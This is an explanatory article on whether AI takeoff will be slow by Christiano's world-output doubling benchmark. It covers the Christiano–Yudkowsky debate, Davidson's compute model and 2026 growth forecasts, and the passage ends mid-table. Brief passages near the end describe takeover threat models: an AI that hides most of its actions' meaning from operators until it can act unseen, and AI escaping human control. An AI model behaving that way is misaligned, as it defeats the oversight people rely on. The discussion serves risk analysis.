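# Economic growth as a test of slow AI takeoff: the predictions and the evidence through 2026

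## World output, doubling times and the meaning of takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to having a dominant one. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about how fast this will happen, partly because a fast takeoff would leave governments and AI developers little time to correct mistakes. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

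World output grows by a little over 3% a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. Christiano expects AI to speed up growth well before the most powerful systems exist. Others expect growth to stay near its trend until those systems arrive, or doubt that output is the right measure. Many economists expect only modest effects for decades. All of them use a few economic terms that are easy to confuse.

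### Output, growth and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. It includes the price of a loaf of bread sold to a household, but the baker's flour is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already covers it.

World output, or gross world product, is the same total for the whole world, adjusted for inflation, so if every country made 3% more of everything, world output would rise by 3%. Adding countries together means converting their currencies, and the total depends on the conversion method. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses purchasing power parity for its headline figures, which values a haircut in Delhi roughly the same as a haircut in Boston. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also includes figures at market exchange rates. By purchasing power, the United States makes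 up 14.8% of the world economy and China 19.3%, according to *Assessing global potential output growth*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by de Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues (2026). An extra percentage point of growth in the United States alone therefore adds only about 0.15 percentage points to world growth.

Nominal growth is growth in money terms, and real growth leaves out price changes. If a barber gives 1,000 haircuts at $20 one year and 1,000 at $21 the next, nominal output rises by 5% and real output does not change. The IMF expects consumer prices worldwide to rise by 4.7% in 2026, according to China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). If price rises of that size were counted as growth, the world economy would appear to be on course to double in about nine years.

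Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a workshop makes 110 chairs in the hours it used to take to make 100, its labour productivity has risen by 10%. The gain might come from better tools or from a better way of using the old ones. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If the workshop makes the extra ten chairs by rearranging the floor, with the same tools and hours, the whole gain is TFP.

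De Munnik and colleagues use a standard equation to split growth into these parts:

%ΔY = α × %Δ(K/L) + %ΔL + %ΔTFP

Here %Δ means percentage change, Y is real output, K/L is capital per worker, L is total hours worked, and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital per worker by 2% and hours by 1%, and α is 0.4. Growth in capital per worker, which economists call capital deepening, then accounts for 0.8 percentage points of output growth, and the extra hours account for 1 point. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 2%, the sum of the contributions from capital deepening and TFP.

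Economists infer TFP from what remains after the subtraction, so it also picks up reforms, financial crises and improvements in workers' skills. A rise in TFP while firms are adopting AI would be consistent with AI causing it, but would not prove it.

### Doubling times

Growth compounds. At a steady annual rate g, output after T years is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

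T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For growth of 3%, g is 0.03 and T is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after four years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 113 |
| 9% | 8 years | 141 |
| 19% | 4 years | 201 |
| 41% | 2 years | 395 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,600 |

Christiano gave a second benchmark, in which world output should double over eight years (about 9% growth a year) before it first doubles over two years (about 41% a year). The general pattern is that output doubles in 4n years before it doubles in n years.

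Growth need not be steady within the four years. Successive years of 5%, 12%, 22% and 40% growth also double output. But the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. If growth runs at 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, output almost triples in four years, but the takeoff is fast because the tripling depends on the final year and no earlier four-year period contains a doubling. If a year of 60% growth comes between the years of 30% and 100%, the takeoff is slow, because output multiplies by about 2.4 in the four years before the one-year doubling. So a "slow" takeoff could take the world from ordinary growth to annual doubling in about five years.

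A fast takeoff would have few precedents. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked the general 4n-before-n pattern, in which output doubles over 4n years before it doubles over n years, against estimates of world output that reach far back into prehistory. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years before that, and it probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Both cases are uncertain because estimates for such remote periods are sparse. In the same data, the Industrial Revolution did not break the pattern.

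### Output or elapsed time

Christiano used world output to measure takeoff because he wanted to know what the world will look like by the time the most powerful AI systems appear. Test scores are a poor guide to how far AI has changed life outside the test. If AI can do much of the work that people now do for pay, the world should produce far more. Total output also adds up the effects across all industries, so nobody has to guess in advance which tasks AI will be good at. Christiano also treated growth as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. He expected slow takeoff because AI somewhat weaker than the most powerful systems should arrive earlier and already be very useful.

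Christiano described a fast takeoff, by contrast, as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. Output doubles in a little over two and a half years at 30% growth and in about ten weeks at 3,000%. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, replied that growth would more likely stay at about 5% until AI killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth. That scenario has no slow takeoff, and no one would survive to measure a one-year doubling of output.

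The one-year doubling might also never come simply because AI does not speed up growth enough. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, uses "no takeoff" for the belief that AI will not push growth to very high rates, perhaps above 30% a year. Someone can hold this view and still expect superintelligent machines. Because this outcome is possible, a long run of ordinary growth cannot, strictly speaking, show that takeoff is fast. The benchmark can distinguish slow from fast takeoff only when one of the two doublings happens.

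In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed in terms of intelligence rather than economic output. He measured the time between AI of roughly human level and AI that is strongly superintelligent, meaning vastly more capable than all of present humanity's intellect combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives his equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

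The two definitions can easily classify the same takeoff differently. If a project went from human-level AI to superintelligence in eighteen months, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. By Christiano's benchmark, it would be slow if earlier, less capable systems had already doubled world output over four years, but fast if the economy had kept growing at 3% a year until the project succeeded and then doubled within a year.

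*slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, complains that people use "slow" to mean "smooth". It argues that a smooth takeoff might take less calendar time than a sudden one, because developers would be using AI to build better AI throughout. Christiano uses "slow" to describe only the order in which the doublings come.

### World growth in 2026

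Measured growth is nowhere near the rates in the lower rows of the table. In October 2026 the IMF put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and projected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. On 4 December the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projected world growth of 3.2% in 2026, up from its September forecast of 2.9%, and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

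For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year, six times the IMF's figure for 2026. If the IMF's forecast for 2027 is right, growth would have to average almost 25% a year from 2028 to 2030 for output to double between 2026 and 2030.

The dip from 2025 to 2026 has little to do with AI. War in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and the IMF estimates that the net effect is to lower world growth by about 0.3 points this year. Spending on AI has raised growth. An oil shock can therefore hide small AI effects in the world growth figures, but one of this size could not hide growth of 19%.

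The projections deserve less weight than the measured figure for 2025. They assume that AI's influence will stay modest, so they are weak evidence that it will. The IMF assumed that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). De Munnik and colleagues expect the world's potential output, meaning what it can produce at full capacity, to grow by about 3.1% a year through 2029, which includes an assumed AI effect of a few tenths of a point.

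### Revenue, investment, growth and productivity

People discussing an AI boom often conflate four quantities: how much AI companies earn, how much companies invest in AI, how much AI adds to GDP growth, and how it affects productivity. An invented example helps to separate them. In a $30 trillion economy, an AI company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips. It then sells AI services to insurers for $3 billion a year, and the insurers' staff settle 10% more claims an hour.

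The company's revenue is $3 billion a year. GDP does not count that sum separately, because the AI service is an input to insurance, as flour is an input to bread. Revenue also doesn't measure how much the insurers gained, which could be much more than they paid, or less. And revenue that starts small can triple in a year while GDP barely changes.

Investment is the $10 billion. It depends on what the company hopes to earn, and those hopes may prove wrong.

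The contribution to GDP growth is smaller. GDP covers only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the imported chips, which leaves $4 billion, or about 0.013% of the economy. Growth also depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. If the company spends another $10 billion on an identical data centre the following year, that investment adds nothing further to growth.

AI raises productivity when, for example, it helps an insurer's staff process more claims. Such gains can last long after construction stops, but even a great deal of construction may not produce them. Spending on a building boom can by itself lift growth for a few years, but world output seems unlikely to double in four years unless AI does, or greatly speeds up, a large part of the world's work.

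The IMF made much the same distinction in October. According to Hou (2026), in the Chinese-language *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%*, the fund described AI so far as a boost to demand, through investment in hardware and infrastructure, and left open whether productivity gains would follow. De Munnik and colleagues also separate the two effects in their projections for the United States, where new data centres raise potential growth through capital deepening and the use of AI adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. The 0.4 figure is a reasoned guess about the future, calibrated from estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how much labour cost it saves in them.

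The OECD gives a similar range, with AI adding 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people come to use it more widely and intensively. Adding the full 0.6 points to this year's world growth would raise it to 3.8% and shorten the doubling time from 22 years to a little under 19.

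## The slow-takeoff view: large economic effects before the most powerful AI

Christiano offered his benchmark as a forecast. He expected "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before any one-year doubling, and "an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both predictions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky.

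On this view, AI changes the world greatly before anyone builds a superintelligent system. Economic growth would be visibly abnormal by then, so governments would have some time to react, and researchers could test safety methods on systems a little weaker than the dangerous ones. Alexander adds that control would be messier, because the outcome would depend more on many competing companies and states than on whoever built the first superintelligent system.

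Christiano has never been sure that takeoff will be slow. In the years after the essay, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. He later raised that to 40–50%, in a comment on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Almost all of that probability covers cases that only narrowly count as fast, such as output growing by 90% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. He puts the chance of abrupt leaps in what AI can do at less than 10%.

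### Why a weaker AI should come first

Christiano argues that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it earlier. It would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military strength. Because it would be so valuable, somebody will use it when it arrives instead of waiting for something better. He concludes that growth should speed up before the most powerful AI exists.

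He also put the argument in terms of money, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in their 2021 exchange. If a company can raise $20 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier $10 billion should have bought an AI that could merely transform it, and the buyer would have earned six months of "absurd profits". A fast takeoff requires either that investors overlook those profits or that the cheaper AI is far less useful than its price suggests.

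AI also speeds up AI research, and Christiano expects a gradual start there as well. At some point people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of research speed might take six months, he told Yudkowsky, and the one after that three. If every doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twelve months, so even a takeoff that starts slowly can end extremely abruptly. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are improving AI at about the same speed. AI would then need roughly a year to become twice as useful, and he sees no reason for it to overtake people only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds.

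By his own reasoning, a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, and then one day become willing. He also accepted that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers held research back so much that AI never doubled the overall pace of research.

Much of Christiano's 2018 essay responds to arguments for expecting a jump. One argument is that powerful AI may depend on a single missing insight. Christiano replied that AI applications so far had depended relatively little on key insights, and that he knew of few technologies that had depended on them heavily. Another argument is that AI may cross a threshold beyond which it can learn anything given enough time. He thought designers would want that ability enough to accept a slow or expensive version of it, so the first systems over the threshold would be weak.

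The objection about delays in deployment matters most for economic growth. Companies take years to install today's AI, while a superintelligent system might install itself almost at once. If nothing came between the two, AI would have little effect on output until superintelligence arrived. Christiano replies that AI of intermediate ability will take an intermediate time to deploy. Yudkowsky thinks regulation will block most of the gains from such systems, however capable they are.

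The weakest of the three steps is the claim that a slightly worse AI has nearly as large an effect, because two machines can share most of their design and still differ greatly in what they achieve. Christiano responds that developers and investors work hard to make AI useful, an argument he needed to answer the objection from human evolution.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans have built power stations. The gap also opened quickly by evolutionary standards, and Alexander compares the seven million years it took with the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, which he dates from 1955, is about one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling. Alexander calls the comparison forced, but it shows why the analogy is awkward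 for Christiano.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing tools or passing on knowledge. Culture mainly benefits groups, but selection acts mostly on individuals, and it can't favor skills that only become useful many generations later. A few simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, even though selection didn't favor those changes. "When humans build AI, they will be optimizing for usefulness," Christiano wrote, so AI developers should find such easy improvements early and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

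Alexander illustrates the reply with a company that designs excellent products for years but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit all along would have opened the department at the start, so there would have been no leap.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but far from convincing. It depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gave a 50% chance. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems, which he gave only 30%. Researchers have missed large opportunities before, as when the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert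 criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also have a poor understanding of most of the details of a modern AI system, because an automatic training process sets them, and this makes it easier to overlook something important.

Ngo also made a point in Christiano's favour. An animal has to be competent at everything it needs for survival, but an AI can earn money while people fill in for whatever it can't do. This may be a better defence of the economic prediction than the argument about selection, because it holds even if developers overlook large improvements. But AI with many gaps could be useful for years and still suddenly become far more capable once somebody closed the last of them.

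### Whether past growth broke the pattern

Christiano's benchmark also draws on economic history, in which growth has usually sped up in stages. AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions, one around the start of farming and one between 4000 and 3000 BC, but both depend on very sparse data.

AI Impacts took its figures from a 2019 version of a Wikipedia table, most of which came from estimates that the economist J. Bradford DeLong published in 1998.

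The researchers had to extrapolate to test the 6,000-year doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC. To fit the pattern, an earlier doubling had to take no more than 24,000 years. In the last period for which they had figures, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. A doubling required $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace, too long to fit the pattern. This conclusion is reasonable if the figures are roughly right, but a modest error in prehistoric output could change it.

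The Middle Ages were nearly another exception. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years immediately before. The case still fits the pattern because output had already doubled once within the 1,200 years to AD 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

The calculations are hard to check because the accompanying spreadsheet has been marked "temporarily wrong" since May 2020. Christiano had meant to set a threshold that no plausible precedent would break. He accepted that he was probably mistaken, although he doubts the ancient figures and expects revisions to make the accelerations less sharp.

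Of the two great economic transformations on record, farming seems to have broken the pattern and industry did not. Two examples are too few to estimate confidently how often such breaks occur, so the case for slow takeoff depends mostly on the argument about weaker AI.

### Ten economic expectations from 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what his view predicted would happen before the end. Christiano answered in a live chat and put question marks on several answers. The table separates the forecasts in Yudkowsky and Christiano from remarks in which Christiano described the kind of world he had in mind.

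| No. | Expectation | How firmly Christiano put it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Scenario |
| 2 | Demand drives up the prices of inputs for chips and computing "crazily" | Scenario |
| 3 | Semiconductor manufacturing expands massively | Scenario |
| 4 | AI company valuations soar, and the money raised puts a significant share of world output into AI research, hardware and computing clusters | Scenario |
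| 5 | Investment in AI and hardware research reaches trillions of dollars | Scenario, with a tentative bet |
| 6 | AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars | Scenario, "probably" |
| 7 | Google and its peers make up 10–20% of the US economy | Scenario, tentative |
| 8 | Income from coding assistants starts below $10 million a year and then doubles every year | Forecast with rough figures |
| 9 | Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, loses its markup | Firm forecast |
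| 10 | World output grows by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe | Firm forecast, "very likely" |

The expectations about Google's spending, input prices, chip manufacturing and valuations show what Christiano meant by things getting "crazy". He meant a period some years before AI could do something like build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. He gave no dates, but said his prediction would have been wrong if AI had reached that extreme in 2025. In his later comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, he called the 2030s the most likely decade for transformative AI and thought a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue first reached tens of trillions of dollars. His prediction could therefore still be right even if AI revenue had not reached trillions of dollars by 2026.

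Christiano's investment figure is ambiguous. He put spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year and on AI research at about $10 billion, and said he was betting on "something more like trillions". That sounds like an annual figure, but moments later he spoke of trillions in cumulative research. Spending $2 trillion over a decade would satisfy the cumulative reading but fall far short of the annual one. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total AI research spending jumped from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

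Christiano thought steel production would stay flat or even fall during the boom he imagined, because manufacturers would put their new capacity into computers. He also thought the technology companies could grow to 10–20% of the US economy (Google alone was about 1%) without a very large number of people using their AI.

The coding forecast was about Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released that summer and that Christiano thought was still not useful. If coding assistants earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled every year, they would earn $160 million in 2026. He said he would be surprised by big jumps in value but not by a failure to earn money. Growth much faster than he forecast would be evidence against the smooth curve he expected, but it would support his broader claim that AI becomes valuable well before it becomes superintelligent.

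His forecast about Nvidia has less to do with takeoff, since he could be wrong about competition between chip designers and still be right about AI's effect on growth. He thought Nvidia sold its chips at about ten times their cost and that competitors such as Google would erode the markup in the coming years. He expected computing to get cheaper and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose by 50% and Nvidia's by 70%.

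A year of 10% world growth is the expectation closest to the benchmark, though Christiano warned that it might come too late to be much use as a sign. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a rebound from a pandemic should not count, and Yudkowsky said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. They never settled the terms of a bet. Growth of 10% would be extraordinary, since the highest recent figure Christiano found in a quick search was 5.5%, for 2006–2007. But 10% is only about half the average rate needed for a four-year doubling, so a year of it could happen in a takeoff that fails the benchmark.

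Christiano also made some predictions without numbers. He expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries, investment in it to rise rapidly, and coding assistants to improve step by step until they sped up programming very significantly. These predictions are harder to score than the figures in the table, but he stated them more confidently than most of those figures.

### Davidson's model of capabilities and impact

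Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled how fast AI would improve and how its abilities would turn into output, which Christiano's essay did not do. He discussed the model's lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He asked how many years would pass between the first AI that could "readily" take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the first that could take over all of them. These tasks include the mental part of manual jobs and are weighted by their economic value in 2020.

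"Readily" here means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes, and could make them within a year if they treated the work as a priority. There must also be enough computer chips to run all the copies of the AI. The definition doesn't require anyone to have deployed the AI.

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by growth, for example as the number of years between 5% and 30% GDP growth. He explained in the full report, published by Open Philanthropy, that he chose tasks instead because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed most of the effect on GDP.

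His starting point would still have a very large economic effect. World GDP was about $100 trillion, and roughly half went to labour. AI that could do 20% of that work could add about $10 trillion a year if firms adopted it wherever it was profitable.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation used to train an AI with the quality of the training methods:

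effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute rises twelvefold if software becomes twice as efficient, calculations per dollar double, and a company triples its spending. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. His evidence included comparisons between successive language models and between human and chimpanzee brains, and he called it weak.

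A simple calculation in which only human investment drives progress puts the transition at about eight years. Modelling investment more carefully lengthens it to twelve, and allowing AI to automate research cuts it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions and got a median of about three years. The transition took less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%.

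His personal estimate was also about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one. These figures depend heavily on how hard the most capable AI is to build. When he assumed that training it would take a hundred-thousandth as much computation as in his central case, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose to about 40%. In the model, then, takeoff is faster if powerful AI arrives early, which leaves less time for economic effects to build up beforehand.

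The same report, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains how automation raises output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, workers can concentrate on the other half and put twice as much labour into each remaining task. If AI also doubles the output of its own tasks, total output doubles. If AI does far more than that, total output rises further, until the tasks that still need people limit it.

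In a simplified version of the model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). With Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

By this arithmetic, world output would double once AI had automated somewhere between 20% and 50% of tasks. If firms deploy AI as it becomes able to do each task, this supports Christiano's expectation that output will double well before AI can do everything. The upper figures are too high because the simplified version leaves out machines and buildings. In the full model, unlimited AI doing every cognitive task with no extra equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold, though Davidson called that figure a wild guess.

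The model also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, research spending accelerates, and total spending on computing doubles about every three years. Davidson based that pace partly on the semiconductor industry's recent growth and partly on wartime munitions production. The acceleration in spending resembles the investment boom that Christiano described in 2021, but Davidson had to quantify it.

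His main refinement of the slow-takeoff view was to separate a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff. The capabilities takeoff might last about three years. If developers manage to make AI do what people intend, he expected firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually need decades to affect GDP growth noticeably. Workers will resist being replaced, and many people will be reluctant to hand important decisions to machines.

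Davidson was not confident about the ten-year figure. Developers might keep their best systems for their own research and then release superhuman AI all at once, which could make the economic effects sudden. Superhuman AI might also persuade regulators to remove the barriers, or it could ignore the barriers if it escaped human control.

The two speeds complicate Christiano's benchmark. Suppose AI becomes able to do all cognitive work in 2033 and firms take until 2040 to adopt it. Output might then double over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff would count as slow. But most of the growth would come after the most powerful AI arrived, and governments would not have had the economic warning that makes slow takeoff important to people worried about safety.

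Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI's economic impact, excluding its work on AI research, would still be below $3 trillion a year when AI capable of disempowering humanity first existed. His figure was low because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it became that dangerous. He also thought such AI was unlikely before 2030, which would give businesses several years to adopt weaker systems. He called the 15% the least robust probability in his post.

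## The view that output stays near trend until very powerful AI arrives

Yudkowsky expected roughly the outcome that Davidson considered unlikely, in which AI becomes able to disempower humanity before it has had a very large economic effect. In his comments on Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he describes his main expectation as ordinary growth followed by an abrupt end. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as a one-year doubling of output, and if that counted, he was sure that no four-year doubling would come first. Scott Alexander similarly writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that measuring takeoff by output can work even after human extinction, if somebody finds a way to put a dollar value on whatever the AI builds for itself.

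Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had made a similar forecast a year earlier for a different reason. He thought people might lose control of the outcome before growth sped up, even if AI improved gradually and businesses found it very useful. Someone could accept either his argument or Yudkowsky's without accepting the other.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky attributed much of the delay between an invention and its economic effect to law and bureaucracy. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Similarly, he argued that flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and cross-border hiring in place. In his view, governments could already raise output greatly by opening their borders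 and letting people build more houses, but they choose not to. He expected them to restrict houses built by AI too.

Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed the argument a week later, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations, which he called almost worthless economically. He said the same car would be very valuable in a new, fenced city that allowed no other cars, but that nobody builds such cities. He found it quite plausible that a world with open borders and no limits on housing or medical supply would double its output (though perhaps not in four years) before very powerful AI had a major effect on it, but he didn't think we live in such a world.

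He also thought that total output is hard to change suddenly, because it is the sum of a huge number of products, most of which depend on long chains of production. Making one link in a chain much cheaper does little while the other links cost as much as before.

Christiano and Cotra replied that he was looking at the wrong industries. Christiano said that housing and healthcare are slow to change on any view and have little effect on the rest of the economy during a takeoff. He expected growth to begin with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Cotra added software, chip design and shipping logistics, which have few regulations and few customers to persuade. Google, for example, was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips.

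Christiano accepted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse. Yudkowsky answered that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes, and that every developed country restricts immigration.

Differences between jurisdictions help Christiano's case less than they seem to, because his benchmark uses world output. If only China, with 19.3% of the world economy, permitted rapid building and every other country kept growing at 3% a year, China's output would have to multiply by about 5.7 in four years, or grow 54% a year, for world output to double. Meeting the benchmark would therefore require several large economies to permit the building, or one to grow at an unprecedented rate.

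Yudkowsky partly conceded the point on computing. If the production of computing capacity started at 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, world output would rise by less than 10%, but he said the quadrupling would feel to him much more like part of a takeoff. Christiano expected hardware and software for computing to make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

The regulation argument seems strongest for medicine and construction and weakest for data centres and software. It also holds if AI improves smoothly, because output would stay near its trend if nobody were allowed to use the improved AI.

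### Chain reactions and thresholds

Christiano argues that very powerful AI will exist before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that this could be true and still give no useful warning. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor started, physicists had a reactor that almost worked, but it produced hardly any power.

A reactor depends on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Let k be the average number of further splittings that each one causes. After n rounds:

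activity = starting activity × kⁿ

If k is 0.999, activity falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after 10,000 rounds. If k is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A physicist could turn one reactor into the other by moving a control rod slightly.

Yudkowsky thinks that AI which improves AI may behave similarly. Below the threshold, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, so progress dies out unless people keep supplying it, while above the threshold it sustains itself. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI systems in about 10,000 years, an instant in evolutionary time. He suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour.

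The same physics partly supports Christiano. If an outside source keeps adding neutrons while k is below 1, activity settles at the strength of the source divided by (1 − k). That is 10 times the source when k is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. In AI, human researchers are the outside source. Their work would become much more productive before AI could sustain progress alone, and how much warning this gave would depend on how fast k rose. A rise from 0.9 to 1 over ten years would be obvious to everyone in the field, but a rise over one month might not be.

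Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to this point when they discussed how long a given AI would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. Christiano pictured that time falling smoothly, perhaps halving every year, so that an AI that needed two years would exist years before one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come years earlier. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about how long the first AI able to do this at all would need. Yudkowsky expected it to need fairly little time, while Christiano expected it to need a long time and later AIs to need less. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

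Some thresholds depend on the AI's situation as well as its ability. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it would act as soon as it could hide everything. People would not see a smaller attack before the large one, even if the AI's ability to hide its actions had improved gradually.

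### Most of the ideas and little of the effect

Christiano's argument depends on a slightly worse AI having nearly as large an effect as the most powerful one. Yudkowsky called this a massively invalid step, because a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the ability of a later system with all 20. He asked where to find the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used most of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

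These examples show that a near-copy can fail while the original takes almost the whole market. But Amazon and Bitcoin each spent years at less than a tenth of their later value, so the examples do not show that the winner's effect arrives all at once. An AI company that grew as Amazon did would have no close rival, yet its growth would still appear in economic data long before its peak.

AlphaGo is a better example for Yudkowsky. This program, from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought it used only a small amount of new technology. Christiano tried to measure the jump against the earlier trend, in which Go programs gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. DeepMind put a successor to AlphaGo about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of progress in about five. Some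 of that gain came from faster hardware, and some reflected an inflated measurement. Christiano first estimated that the program was about five years ahead of the trend, then revised this to about ten.

He attributed the jump to earlier neglect of Go. Hardly anyone had spent money on it, so a large laboratory could make rapid progress as soon as it tried. He expected far more competition over any AI that could transform the economy, and large jumps become rarer as more people work on a technology.

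Yudkowsky doubted that investment would go to the right approach to AI. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aircraft had very little to do with most transport spending at the time. Even in the middle of an investment boom, he said, somebody might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for important facts that people could discover but few yet know. He thought Christiano's forecast required a world with no large secrets about how to build AI.

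Christiano replied that a new invention usually needs a lot of improvement before it matters, and that an industry forms around it in the meantime. He considered the atomic bomb the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. Even in that case, the United States already accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the project to build the bomb took several years and a couple of percent of that world total. He challenged Yudkowsky to name other technologies with such a sudden impact, and Yudkowsky again offered the Wright brothers. Their aircraft was a sudden breakthrough, but it had no sudden effect on output.

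### What Yudkowsky's model allowed and nearly forbade

Yudkowsky made fewer economic predictions than Christiano, but he said how he would react to several of the numbers. The table lists his reactions from both conversations. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as people can.

| Observation before any catastrophe | Yudkowsky's reaction in September 2021 |
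|---|---|
| AI investment and revenue in the trillions of dollars | "pretty darn prohibited" |
| Romantic chatbots become a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years | Allowed |
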